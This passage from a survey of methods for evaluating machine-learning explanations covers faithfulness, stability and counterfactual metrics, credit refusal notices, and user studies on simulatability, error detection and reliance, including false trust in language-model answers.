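The rival chart predicts each single removal exactly, but its shares add up to 0.80, while the full removal lowers the score by only 0.70. SHAP predicts the full removal correctly but is slightly wrong about removing income or debt alone. Which chart is more faithful therefore depends on which changes the researcher tests. Yeh and colleagues prove this more generally. They show that several well-known techniques, including single-removal attributions and the Shapley values on which SHAP is based, each achieve the lowest possible infidelity for some choice of changes.

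Other measures suit explanations that name some inputs without giving them numbers. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for models that process text, introduced two of them for rationales, the snippets of text that support a prediction:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only the named inputs kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with the named inputs removed)

Sufficiency measures how much the score drops after keeping only the named inputs. Despite the name, lower is better, because the score should barely drop if those inputs are enough to support the prediction. Comprehensiveness measures how much the score drops after removing them, and higher is better because the score should drop a lot if the prediction depends on them.

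For the same applicant, an explanation that names income scores 0.40 on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. One that names credit history scores 0.60 on sufficiency and 0.10 on comprehensiveness. The income explanation is better by both measures.

Now suppose the lender retrains the model. An applicant with all three advantages still scores 0.90 and one with none still scores 0.20, but some scores in between change. High income alone now gives 0.60, and so does high income with low debt. Long credit history gives 0.30 alone and 0.80 with low debt.

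| Named input | Score if only it is kept | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score if it is removed | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Long credit history | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Sufficiency now favours income and comprehensiveness favours credit history, and both calculations are correct. Income alone supports a fairly high score, but the other two advantages almost make up for its absence. Credit history adds little by itself, but removing it lowers the score more. The better explanation depends on whether the reader wants to know which feature comes closest to being enough on its own or which one would lower the score most if removed.

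Removing an input may also leave the score unchanged when another input carries the same information, even if the model was using the one removed. A program must replace the missing value with another, and the resulting case may be unlike any the model learned from. Some researchers avoid this by removing the inputs from the training data and retraining the model. That tests how informative the inputs are, but on a different model from the one that made the prediction.

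A technique's own measure of fit can also mislead. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, trained a decision tree to identify which of 12 copyists wrote samples from the twelfth-century Avila Bible. They then used LIME to explain one prediction and checked the explanation against the tree's own rules. With the original ten measurements of the writing, LIME ranked all the ones the tree had used at the top and gave the correct direction for each. After they replaced three randomly chosen measurements with a meaningless value, LIME's explanation became wrong, especially about direction, yet its fit score (R², where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.13 to 0.39. This was a single prediction, but it shows that a better fit score doesn't guarantee a better explanation.

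### Stability and size

Stability indicators measure how much an explanation changes when the case changes slightly. The version that Yeh and colleagues propose is max-sensitivity:

max-sensitivity = the largest value of ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖ over all cases y within distance r of x

Φ(x) is the explanation of case x, and the double bars measure the distance between two explanations. Lower values mean greater stability.

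The smallest possible change to an applicant in the invented model flips one yes-or-no input. Removing the long credit history changes the applicant's SHAP shares from 0.35, 0.10 and 0.25 to 0.35, 0 and 0.25, a distance of 0.10. Removing low debt instead changes the explanation by 0.25, and removing high income changes it by 0.35. Max-sensitivity is the largest of these distances, 0.35. Some other stability measures count only neighbouring cases that receive the same prediction. That condition would exclude the applicant without high income, whom the lender refuses, and lower the result to 0.25.

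A chart that showed 0.35, 0.10 and 0.25 for every applicant would have a max-sensitivity of zero, the best possible score. Yeh and colleagues also note that a constant explanation is the best one if sensitivity is the only measure. An explanation should change when the model's reasoning does, so stability is only useful if the explanation is also faithful. Stability and faithfulness don't always conflict, however. When the researchers averaged the explanations of nearby inputs, moderate smoothing improved both sensitivity and infidelity in most cases.

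Researchers define the size of an explanation in many ways, including the number of inputs with non-zero attributions, the number of conditions in a rule, the depth of a tree and the number of words in a text. Some use the explanation's file size in bytes, because simple explanations should compress better. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez propose effective complexity, the smallest number of top-ranked inputs that keeps the expected error within a chosen tolerance when all the other inputs vary.

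The SHAP chart has three non-zero bars. If income and debt stay favourable, the lender approves the applicant whatever the credit history, so two inputs are enough to fix the decision. If only income stays favourable and the four combinations of the other inputs are equally likely, the decision changes in one case out of four. Effective complexity is therefore two with a tolerance of 5% and one with a tolerance of 30%. Effective complexity is more informative than a count of non-zero bars because it reflects what the model does, but somebody still has to choose the tolerance.

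When an explanation consists of examples, its size is the number of examples. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez also measured how well examples represented a model's predictions and how much they differed from one another. They used three techniques to choose six typical images of each digit for a model that recognises handwritten digits. K-medoids chose the most representative but least varied images, while ProtoDash chose the least representative but most varied. All the 4s that K-medoids chose had open tops, so a reader might conclude that the model recognises only open 4s, although it also recognises closed ones.

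### Measuring counterfactuals

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) gives standard formulas for the size of the change from the original case x to the counterfactual x′:

sparsity = the number of inputs i for which xᵢ ≠ x′ᵢ

proximity = the sum of |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| over all inputs

Suppose another lender refuses an applicant with an income of £30,000 and debts of £8,000. One counterfactual raises the income by £15,000. Another raises it by £4,000 and cuts the debts by £3,000. The first has a sparsity of 1 and a proximity of 15,000, and the second has a sparsity of 2 and a proximity of 7,000. Lower is better on both measures, so the first counterfactual is better on sparsity and the second is better on proximity.

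The distance also depends on units. Two more years of credit history would add 2 to the proximity, while £2,000 of income would add 2,000, so researchers usually rescale the inputs first. Papers also differ on whether higher or lower scores are better. In *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2019), which introduced the DiCE technique, higher values of sparsity and proximity are better. *CEL* (2026), a library and benchmark, reports sparsity as the fraction of inputs changed, so lower values are better.

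*CEL* also measures validity, the share of counterfactuals that reach the target prediction, and plausibility, an estimate of how likely the new case is given the data. Other researchers check actionability, for example by counting the counterfactuals that leave a person's age unchanged. Improving one measure can worsen another. In *DiCoFlex* (2025), a new technique produced more varied counterfactuals than competing methods but changed more of the categorical inputs, and the paper concludes that no method optimises all the usual measures at once.

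These indicators can also be circular. Many techniques search for the counterfactual with the smallest change, so a good proximity score may only confirm that the search worked. To avoid this, the DiCE paper used evaluation measures that differed from the formula the method optimises.

*Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) repeats the common assumption that changing fewer inputs "enhances interpretability". An explanation with one change is quicker to read than one with two, but sparsity doesn't measure how easy the changes are to imagine or achieve. An applicant may find a modest pay rise and a smaller debt easier to imagine and achieve than a 50% pay rise.

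### Why measures of faithfulness disagree

The result for the retrained loan model can also occur with other models. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each rank explanations in the opposite order to the others. The paper's example model has four inputs and gives the case being explained a score of 20. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, each explanation names its two highest-rated inputs.

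| Attributions to the four inputs | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each measure picks a different winner. The model isn't peculiar either, since adding a feature never lowers its score.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that a measure of faithfulness consists of three choices: which altered inputs to test the model on (the comparisons), which response counts in the explanation's favour (the assessment rule), and how to combine the results into one number (the aggregation). They rewrite eight published measures in this form, including the five below.

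| Measure | Comparisons | Assessment rule | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Chosen changes to the input | The predicted change in score should match the actual one | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of inputs replaced | Larger total attributions should go with larger falls in score | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Named inputs removed | The score should fall | None needed |
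| Area over the perturbation curve | Top-ranked inputs altered in growing numbers | The score should fall | Mean |
| Sufficiency | Only named inputs kept | The score should stay high | None needed |

Shanklin and colleagues argue that there are so many measures of faithfulness because the requirement itself is incomplete, not because researchers have rival ideas of what faithfulness is or measure the same quantity with different errors. Accuracy can only be judged against a definite claim, and an explanation alone doesn't determine what that claim is. People can read an attribution chart as a forecast of changes in the score, as a ranking, or as a selection of the inputs that mattered, and the right reading depends on how the chart is used. If this is right, researchers should justify each choice of measure by what the explanation is for, rather than look for one correct measure.

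This account fits the loan example well, where the two measures assessed different things. However, the framework includes only measures that test an explanation against the model's scores, so it is less surprising that all eight share a standard of accuracy. A researcher who thinks an explanation must match the computation inside the model has a different idea of faithfulness, and specifying the use may not settle that dispute. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to attributions and rationales for prediction models.

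### Reasons for refusing credit

Their test case is the notice a US lender must send when it refuses someone credit. The law requires the notice to give the "principal reasons". According to the official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements the law, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and may choose its own method of selecting reasons. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the regulator, confirmed that the duty applies fully to complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025 and amended other parts of Regulation B in 2026, but the duty to give accurate reasons remains.

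Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose the reasons, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. The procedure groups related inputs into factors, such as credit history. It compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and divides the difference in their scores among the factors, using a version of SHAP's averaging over every order. The notice lists the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues show that this amounts to ranking notices by a variant of faithfulness correlation, and ask whether the notice's purpose justifies the choices involved.

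They find good grounds for choosing a reference profile close to the line between approval and refusal. The notice explains why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them, and should help them see where they fell short. One of the regulator's example methods compares the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the passing mark. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, but its published example uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile on every input.

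They find the treatment of combined effects harder to justify. In their example, a short credit history and high utilisation (using much of one's available credit) raise the model's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors.

| Factor | Share under the bank's method | Fall in risk score if only this factor is corrected |
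|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries, although correcting either of the other factors would help the applicant more. If the utilisation figure were an error in the credit file, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. That is a serious failing in a document meant to help people find mistakes and improve their applications.

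Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone can also fail. Suppose the model applies a penalty if either of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so both factors appear to have no effect. Shanklin and colleagues therefore leave the question open. A lender that keeps the bank's method would have to explain why dividing up the combined effect should decide what applicants learn. Shanklin and colleagues also leave the assessment rule and the aggregation for later work, so even this detailed case justifies only part of a measure.

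### Which audiences the numbers serve

The argument for using computed indicators with every audience has three premises: everyone needs explanations that are true of the model, the indicators detect whether explanations are true of the model, and people will understand a true explanation if it is short.

Explanations clearly need to be true. An applicant given a false reason may spend a year correcting the wrong thing, and is less able than an engineer to discover the error.

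The indicators can rank two relevant inputs differently, but they often all give poor scores to an explanation that is plainly false. Suppose a technique identifies the applicant's postcode as important, although neither version of the loan model uses it. Removing the postcode changes nothing, so comprehensiveness is 0. Keeping only the postcode leaves a score of 0.20, so sufficiency is 0.70. Both results are worse than those for income or credit history in either version. Another useful test replaces the model's learned numbers with random ones and runs the technique again. If a heatmap barely changes, it probably reveals little about what the model had learned.

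A short explanation can still be hard to understand. Ehsan and colleagues' robot displayed five accurate numbers, but few of the AI students worked out what they meant. Computed indicators also don't measure wording. If the lender relabelled "long credit history" as "input 2", the chart's infidelity, stability and number of bars would stay the same, but applicants would no longer know what the label referred to. DFKI's *Categorization Scheme*, the website for Dembinsky and colleagues' framework, acknowledges that only evaluation with people can establish actual interpretability and describes parsimony as a proxy for it.

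Computed indicators are more useful for rejecting an explanation that fails every reasonable test than for declaring one good because of its score or choosing a winner by a small margin. The indicators conflict, developers can tune techniques to them, and few have a threshold that separates good explanations from bad. Dembinsky and colleagues also did not test how the metrics behave in practice. A machine learning expert can still use the indicators to reject explanations, provided that they choose the comparisons before seeing the results. Without a threshold, they can at least check whether a technique beats random attributions.

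These numbers help domain experts and non-technical users mainly when someone else uses them. A doctor gains little from seeing an infidelity of 0.0017 beside a heatmap, but she benefits if an engineer has already discarded the techniques that produce false heatmaps. The audience can also influence the choice of measure. For the credit notices, what applicants need to learn gives a reason to prefer some comparisons over others. A measure chosen this way can test whether a notice contains the right reasons, but not whether applicants understand them.

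Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez similarly intend their metrics to reduce the number of explanations that researchers show to participants, which saves time and money. Faithfulness is a safer filter than size, because a lender that tested only the shortest explanations might never discover that its applicants would have understood a longer one better.

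## Indicators taken from what people can do

Researchers can test whether people understand an explanation by giving them a task and scoring the results. Three performance indicators are common. Simulatability is how well people can predict the model's output. Error detection is how well they can tell when the model is wrong. Appropriate reliance means accepting the model's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Someone who can predict every decision of the hypothetical lender's model may still be unable to tell which approved applicants will fail to repay.

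### Predicting the model's output

The usual score for simulatability is the share of a person's predictions that match the model's output. For models that output an amount, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used the simulation error:

simulation error = |m − u|

Here m is the model's prediction and u is the person's guess of that prediction. Someone who guesses $1.1 million when the model predicts $1.3 million has an error of $200,000. The guess is scored against the model's prediction, even if that prediction is wrong.

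An explanation can reveal this answer if people see it while they are predicting. The SHAP chart for an applicant to the lender starts at 0.20 and adds 0.35, 0.10 and 0.25. Anyone who can add will get 0.90 and answer "approve" without learning anything that would help with the next applicant. A technique that only showed the model's decision as a colour would get a perfect score. Researchers can prevent this by hiding the explanations during the test and asking about new cases. They can also leave an explanation on screen and ask what the model would do with an altered version of the case.

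Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used both designs. They tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one computer science or statistics course. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, participants studied 16 cases with the model's outputs and then predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same 16 cases with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the model's output for edited cases, first without and then with an explanation of the original case.

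Two other features made the test stricter than the *Anchors* study. The model was wrong on half of the cases in the forward test, so participants couldn't do well by giving the true answer. They also had to answer every question, so a technique gained nothing from explanations that cover only a few cases.

Before seeing explanations, participants predicted about 71% of outputs correctly for the income model and 63% for the review model. LIME raised accuracy on the income model by 11 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 20 points. Explanations that showed a similar typical case, called a prototype, raised accuracy in the counterfactual tests by almost 10 points. No other technique had a statistically detectable effect, and neither did a combination of four techniques. Even the two positive results are uncertain, because the researchers made 20 comparisons and about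 one would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The confidence intervals are also wide, so the other techniques may have useful effects that the study did not detect.

In one failure, the anchor for a positive verdict on a film review was the single word "bittersweet". The edited review had "teary" instead, so the rule no longer applied and people could not use it to predict what the model would do.

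*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, which covers 97 user studies, found that explanations had mixed effects on measured understanding but tended to make people feel that they understood more.

Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026), in *Transferable XAI*, extended the idea to people who use several related models. Someone who has learned how a model estimates the risk of heart disease may wrongly apply the same reasoning to a model for diabetes, although chest pain matters more for heart disease. Participants, who knew little about AI, understood the second model best when its explanation showed how its weights differed from the first model's, but these explanations took more mental effort.

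These studies all used people. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models used in their place can bypass the explanation.

### Six heatmap techniques on three tasks

The best-known large experiment on simulatability, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021), used images and gathered data from 1,150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The main analyses cover the 723 who passed the screening, about 240 for each of three tasks.

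In the first task, a model distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow, instead of the animal. The second task used leaves from two plant families that people could not tell apart by shape, so they had to discover which finer details the model used. The third task used photographs of kit foxes and red foxes from ImageNet, a large image collection. The model often confused these species, and it had misclassified half of the pictures in the study.

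Each participant was in one of eight groups, with about 30 people per group in each task. Six groups saw heatmaps from different techniques, and a seventh saw no explanation. The eighth, a control group, saw a heatmap calculated without the model, which coloured the parts of the picture most likely to catch the eye. This control tests whether a heatmap helps even when it gives no information about the model, for instance by making people look harder.

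Participants studied five images with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new images without explanations. They did this three times, and could look back at the training images so that the test did not depend on memory. The researchers scored each technique by comparing its group with the group that saw no explanation:

Utility after K training images = accuracy with explanations ÷ accuracy without explanations

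The table shows the calculation for GradCAM, one of the six techniques, on the husky and wolf task.

| Training images so far | With GradCAM | No explanation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77.6% | 55.7% | 1.39 |
| 10 | 85.7% | 66.2% | 1.29 |
| 15 | 84.1% | 62.9% | 1.34 |

The average of the three ratios is 1.34, which matches the published overall Utility score. People who trained with GradCAM were therefore about 34% more accurate, in relative terms, than people who trained without explanations. (In percentage points, the average gain was about 21.)

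The next table gives the Utility scores for all the techniques. Bold marks those that did significantly better than no explanation.

| Heatmap | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| GradCAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
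| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Non-informative control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The control scores are close to 1 or below it, so simply showing a heatmap does not explain the gains on the first two tasks. Colin and colleagues conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but on the leaves task the control group did slightly better than the group with no explanation.

No technique was best on every task. Saliency was among the least useful for huskies and wolves but among the most useful for leaves. Only SmoothGrad helped significantly on both of these tasks, and no technique clearly helped with the foxes.

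The researchers then tested whether faithfulness could explain these differences. They measured it with Deletion, which removes the most highlighted pixels step by step and records how far the model's score falls. Techniques with better faithfulness scores were not more useful to people, and may have been slightly less so, which is a reason not to choose between established techniques by such a score. Faithfulness may still matter, because the control heatmap, which had nothing to do with the model, helped nobody. Another measure of faithfulness might have ranked the six techniques differently.

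Colin and colleagues suspect that heatmaps failed on the foxes because they show which parts of an image influenced the model but not which features of those parts mattered. A highlighted ear could mean that the model responded to the ear's width, its point or its colour. Techniques were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike, and the foxes' regions looked very alike, which supports this explanation. But there were only three tasks, so some other difference between the fox task and the other two could be responsible.

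### Spotting the model's mistakes

A test of error detection needs one score for the share of correct predictions that people recognise as correct and another for the share of wrong predictions that they recognise as wrong. Someone who distrusts every prediction will catch all the mistakes but also reject all the correct ones.

In *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Labarta, Kulicheva and colleagues (2024) showed 139 people, many of them university students, photographs, each with an explanation and its true label. Participants judged whether the model had classified each photograph correctly. The model was right half the time, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

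People correctly judged whether a prediction was right or wrong 60% of the time with GradCAM and 56% of the time with SHAP. Although accuracy was similar, GradCAM seems to have mostly encouraged people to trust the predictions, while SHAP seems to have mostly encouraged doubt. With GradCAM, people recognised 78% of the correct predictions but only about 42% of the wrong ones. With SHAP, they recognised 34% of the correct predictions and 78% of the wrong ones.

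The best result, 70%, came from showing how confident the model was in its top three answers. These scores don't show how the model reached its prediction, but they are much easier to produce than a heatmap. A developer who wants people to catch mistakes should therefore check that an explanation does better than a confidence score. The test was also unrealistic in one respect, since people who use a model to classify a picture don't already know the true label.

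In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, Ford and Keane (2025) asked 98 people who did not know Kannada, a script used in southern India, to judge a model that reads handwritten Kannada digits. They did not give participants the answer, but showed three examples with each prediction. One group saw the examples the model treated as most similar to the digit, and the other saw more typical examples of the predicted class. When the model is wrong, typical examples make it easier to see that the digit doesn't belong to that class.

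People shown typical examples rated the model's wrong predictions at 2.49 on a five-point scale of correctness, while people shown the other kind of example rated them at 2.83. Both groups rated the correct predictions at about 4.3, so the typical examples made people more doubtful only when the model was wrong. The study had no group without examples, so it cannot show how much either kind helped.

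People who can predict a model's output may still miss its mistakes. In the first apartment experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, participants who could see how the two-input model worked were better at predicting its prices but worse at correcting its worst mistake, a price far too high for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom and did not account for the unusual combination. The researchers found the same pattern with 750 new participants and prices closer to the US median.

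In a third experiment, about 1,000 people estimated the prices themselves before they saw the model. Those who saw its workings corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. Making their own estimates first may have led them to notice the strange apartments before the model's details distracted them. If so, error-detection scores depend partly on whether people make their own estimates before or after seeing the model, and researchers should keep that order the same for every technique they compare.

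### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice

Reliance concerns what people do with the model's prediction once they have it. A common measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|

Weight of advice measures how far people move from their first estimate toward a model's prediction. Someone who first estimates $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1.1 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. A value of 1 means that the person adopted the prediction completely. The measure doesn't show whether people should have followed the prediction, so a technique that made them adopt every wrong prediction would still score very well.

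Two error rates avoid this problem:

wrongly accepted = wrong advice that people accept ÷ all wrong advice

wrongly rejected = correct advice that people reject ÷ all correct advice

Suppose that loan officers review 100 past applications whose outcomes the lender knows. The model's advice is correct for 80 and wrong for 20.

| | Advice only | Advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 68 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
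| Wrong advice accepted | 12 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Wrongly rejected | 15% | 5% |
| Wrongly accepted | 60% | 80% |
| Correct decisions | 76 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

The explanation improves the officers' overall accuracy from 76% to 80%, but they now catch only four of the model's mistakes instead of eight. They do better because they agree more often with a model that is usually right. If the model were right only half the time, and the officers' error rates when it is right and when it is wrong stayed the same, the explanation would lower their accuracy from 62.5% to 57.5%. Overall accuracy therefore depends on how often the model is right in the test, so researchers should also report both error rates.

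In a reliance test, people see the model's prediction and decide whether it is right. They can see the explanation throughout, and it can't leak a prediction they already have.

### Experts at their own work

Several studies have tested reliance on real professional tasks. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) worked with three professional fraud analysts who review online purchases that a model flags as doubtful. The analysts first saw only the purchase details, then the details with the model's risk score, and finally both with an explanation. Each explanation listed the six inputs that most affected the score, according to LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter.

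Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the study with the same analysts and made it more realistic. Fraud made up 15% of the purchases, as in the analysts' normal work, instead of 50%. The analysts could also pass a difficult case to a senior colleague. The researchers added two kinds of non-informative explanation. One listed randomly chosen inputs, and the other listed irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

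They also measured the revenue lost through wrong decisions, as a share of what perfect decisions would bring in. Suppose that one of ten $100 purchases is fraudulent. By the researchers' estimates, which include future business, the nine genuine purchases are worth $3,600. An analyst who makes one mistake is 90% accurate whichever mistake it is, but blocking a genuine purchase costs $80, or 2.2% of the $3,600, while approving the fraudulent one costs $300, or 8.3%.

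| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, first study | Seconds per case, first study | Accuracy, second study | Seconds per case, second study | Revenue lost, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details | 62.0% | 60 | 76.6% | 79 | 9.5% |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 45 | 82.2% | 51 | 8.9% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50 | 83.2% | 58 | 11.6% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 46 | 81.9% | 67 | 9.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43 | 80.9% | 66 | 10.0% |
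| With random inputs | – | – | 82.7% | 56 | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant inputs | – | – | 81.2% | 62 | 9.7% |

In the first study, the explanations appeared to restore some of the accuracy the analysts lost when they saw the score, but the improvement was not statistically significant. In the second, no explanation improved accuracy or revenue over the score alone, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed the analysts down significantly. Random inputs did as well as real explanations, but the analysts reported more confidence in their decisions with the real ones.

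The study had only three analysts, who worked through the conditions in a fixed order. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts may have become better at ignoring explanations by the end, which would make the random and irrelevant ones look better than they are. The study is still good evidence that these lists of inputs brought no large benefit in this job. It also shows the value of including a group that sees the score without an explanation. The researchers criticise an earlier study of five anaesthetists because it compared an explained model only with the doctors' unaided judgement, so any benefit could have come from the model's predictions alone.

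Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, found that people did better with explanations than with a model's score alone. At a Siemens factory, 48 workers inspected 200 images of circuit boards for defects. In a separate online experiment, 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Everyone saw the model's score, and a random half also saw a heatmap of the regions behind it. The researchers reported balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on normal images and accuracy on images with a defect or lesion.

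| | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Wrongly rejected | 6.5% | 1.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% |
| Wrongly accepted | 13.6% | 3.1% | 42.3% | 49.2% |

The heatmaps helped the factory workers accept more of the correct advice and less of the wrong advice, without taking longer. The radiologists also became more accurate, but they accepted more of the model's mistakes. Senoner and colleagues attribute the better performance to experts following correct predictions and overruling wrong ones, but this explanation holds only for the factory workers.

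The figures for wrong advice come from very few images. The models' published accuracy implies that each made only five mistakes (two missed defects or lesions and three false alarms). For the radiologists, the difference between 42.3% and 49.2% is about a third of an image per person. Longer tests, or tests that include more of the model's mistakes, would measure this rate better.

The factory heatmaps may have worked because people could check them. A worker could compare the highlighted part of a circuit board with an on-screen picture of a faultless board. A fraud analyst who learns that the delivery address raised the risk score still can't see whether the purchase is fraudulent. Expertise seems to have mattered less. When the researchers repeated the factory task with people from Mechanical Turk, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, close to the 7.7-point gain among factory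 workers.

### False trust in language models' answers

Many people now get explanations from language models, which can write a fluent justification for a wrong answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested how such explanations affect people who cannot check the answer themselves. They gave 125 high school graduates eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems each, taken from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Each problem came with an answer from DeepSeek R1, a model from early 2025, and four of the eight answers were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for every right judgement.

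The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only the model's answers. Another also saw the model's reasoning trace, the text it generates before answering, and a third saw a summary of the trace. The fourth group saw an argument that the answer was correct, and the fifth saw arguments both for and against it. A second model wrote these arguments after the first model had answered.

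The researchers defined false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. The table also gives the share of wrong answers that people accepted.

| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Judgements that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
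| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, but their figures only partly support this. False trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest in the group that saw no explanation, at 47.3%. It was 41.9% in the group that saw a reasoning trace. People in the trace group accepted almost exactly as many wrong answers as those who saw no explanation, but their false trust was lower because they accepted more correct ones.

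Only the one-sided argument increased acceptance of wrong answers, by about four points. Arguments on both sides reduced it by about seven. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance. Arguments on both sides are promising because no other explanation in the study reduced acceptance of wrong answers by more than a few points while also increasing acceptance of correct ones. Even with them, people accepted nearly half of the wrong answers.

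The effects also seemed to vary with people's knowledge. Among participants who said they knew how to solve a problem, those who saw only the answer judged correctly 80% of the time, more than any group with an explanation. Among those who said they could not solve it, participants who saw only the answer did worst, at 47%, and those who saw the reasoning trace did best, at 59%. Some of these subgroups are small, but the pattern is a reason to record what participants know about each problem as well as their general education level.

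### Matching the indicator to the audience

Simulatability suits machine learning experts best, because anticipating a model's behaviour is part of their job. An engineer about to release the loan model needs to know how it will treat new kinds of applicant. The test should use such cases, and either hide the explanations or ask about altered inputs. Researchers could also test error detection by including a faulty model, like the one that recognised wolves by the snow.

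For domain experts who use a model's advice, appropriate reliance is the better main indicator. Amarasinghe and colleagues object to testing whether people can predict a model's output, because people rarely have to do this in real life and the skill is probably neither necessary nor sufficient for making good decisions with the model's help. They cite an experiment in which success at predicting an AI system did not indicate how well explanations would help people with the actual decision. The apartment study supports the same conclusion. A loan officer, for example, already has the model's output on screen and needs to know when to overrule it. The test should use the officer's real task and take into account how serious different mistakes are. If researchers include extra model mistakes to measure the error rates more precisely, they should recalculate the overall results for the model's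 normal accuracy.

Non-technical users who ask a model for advice also need to rely on it appropriately, but they often cannot check its answers the way a professional could. For example, a patient who gets a diagnosis from a chatbot has to decide whether to believe it or see a doctor. The false-trust study is a reasonable template for testing explanations in this situation. When a mistake could do serious harm, the rate of wrongly accepted advice is the more important one to measure.

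For people subject to a model's decisions, simulatability is easier to defend as a measure when the questions concern their own case, because a refused borrower gains nothing from predicting what the lender will decide about strangers. If a lender refuses an applicant whose only advantage is a high income, for example, researchers could ask the applicant to predict the model's decision after each of four changes to the application.

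| Change to the applicant's situation | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Pays off debts | 0.80 | Approve |
| Builds a longer credit history | 0.60 | Approve |
| Pays off debts but moves to a low-paid job | 0.40 | Refuse |
| Builds a longer credit history but moves to a low-paid job | 0.30 | Refuse |

These questions are a form of counterfactual simulation, and the answers are useful to the borrower. Two of the changes lead to approval and two to refusal, so someone who always predicts approval scores 50%.

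Borrowers may also need to find mistakes in the information the model used. Researchers could give volunteers a mock refusal notice and credit file, with a false entry in half of the files, and ask them to mark anything the borrower should dispute. They should count both the false entries people find and the accurate ones they dispute, because an explanation that merely makes people suspicious will raise both numbers.

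## Indicators taken from what people say

A test like the mock refusal notice needs prepared cases and known answers, so asking borrowers whether they found the notice clear is much quicker. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications measuring trust in AI use a questionnaire. Questionnaires can also cover things that tests miss, such as whether an applicant felt dismissed. But a rating is direct evidence only of how a person feels, and researchers need further checks before treating it as evidence of anything else.

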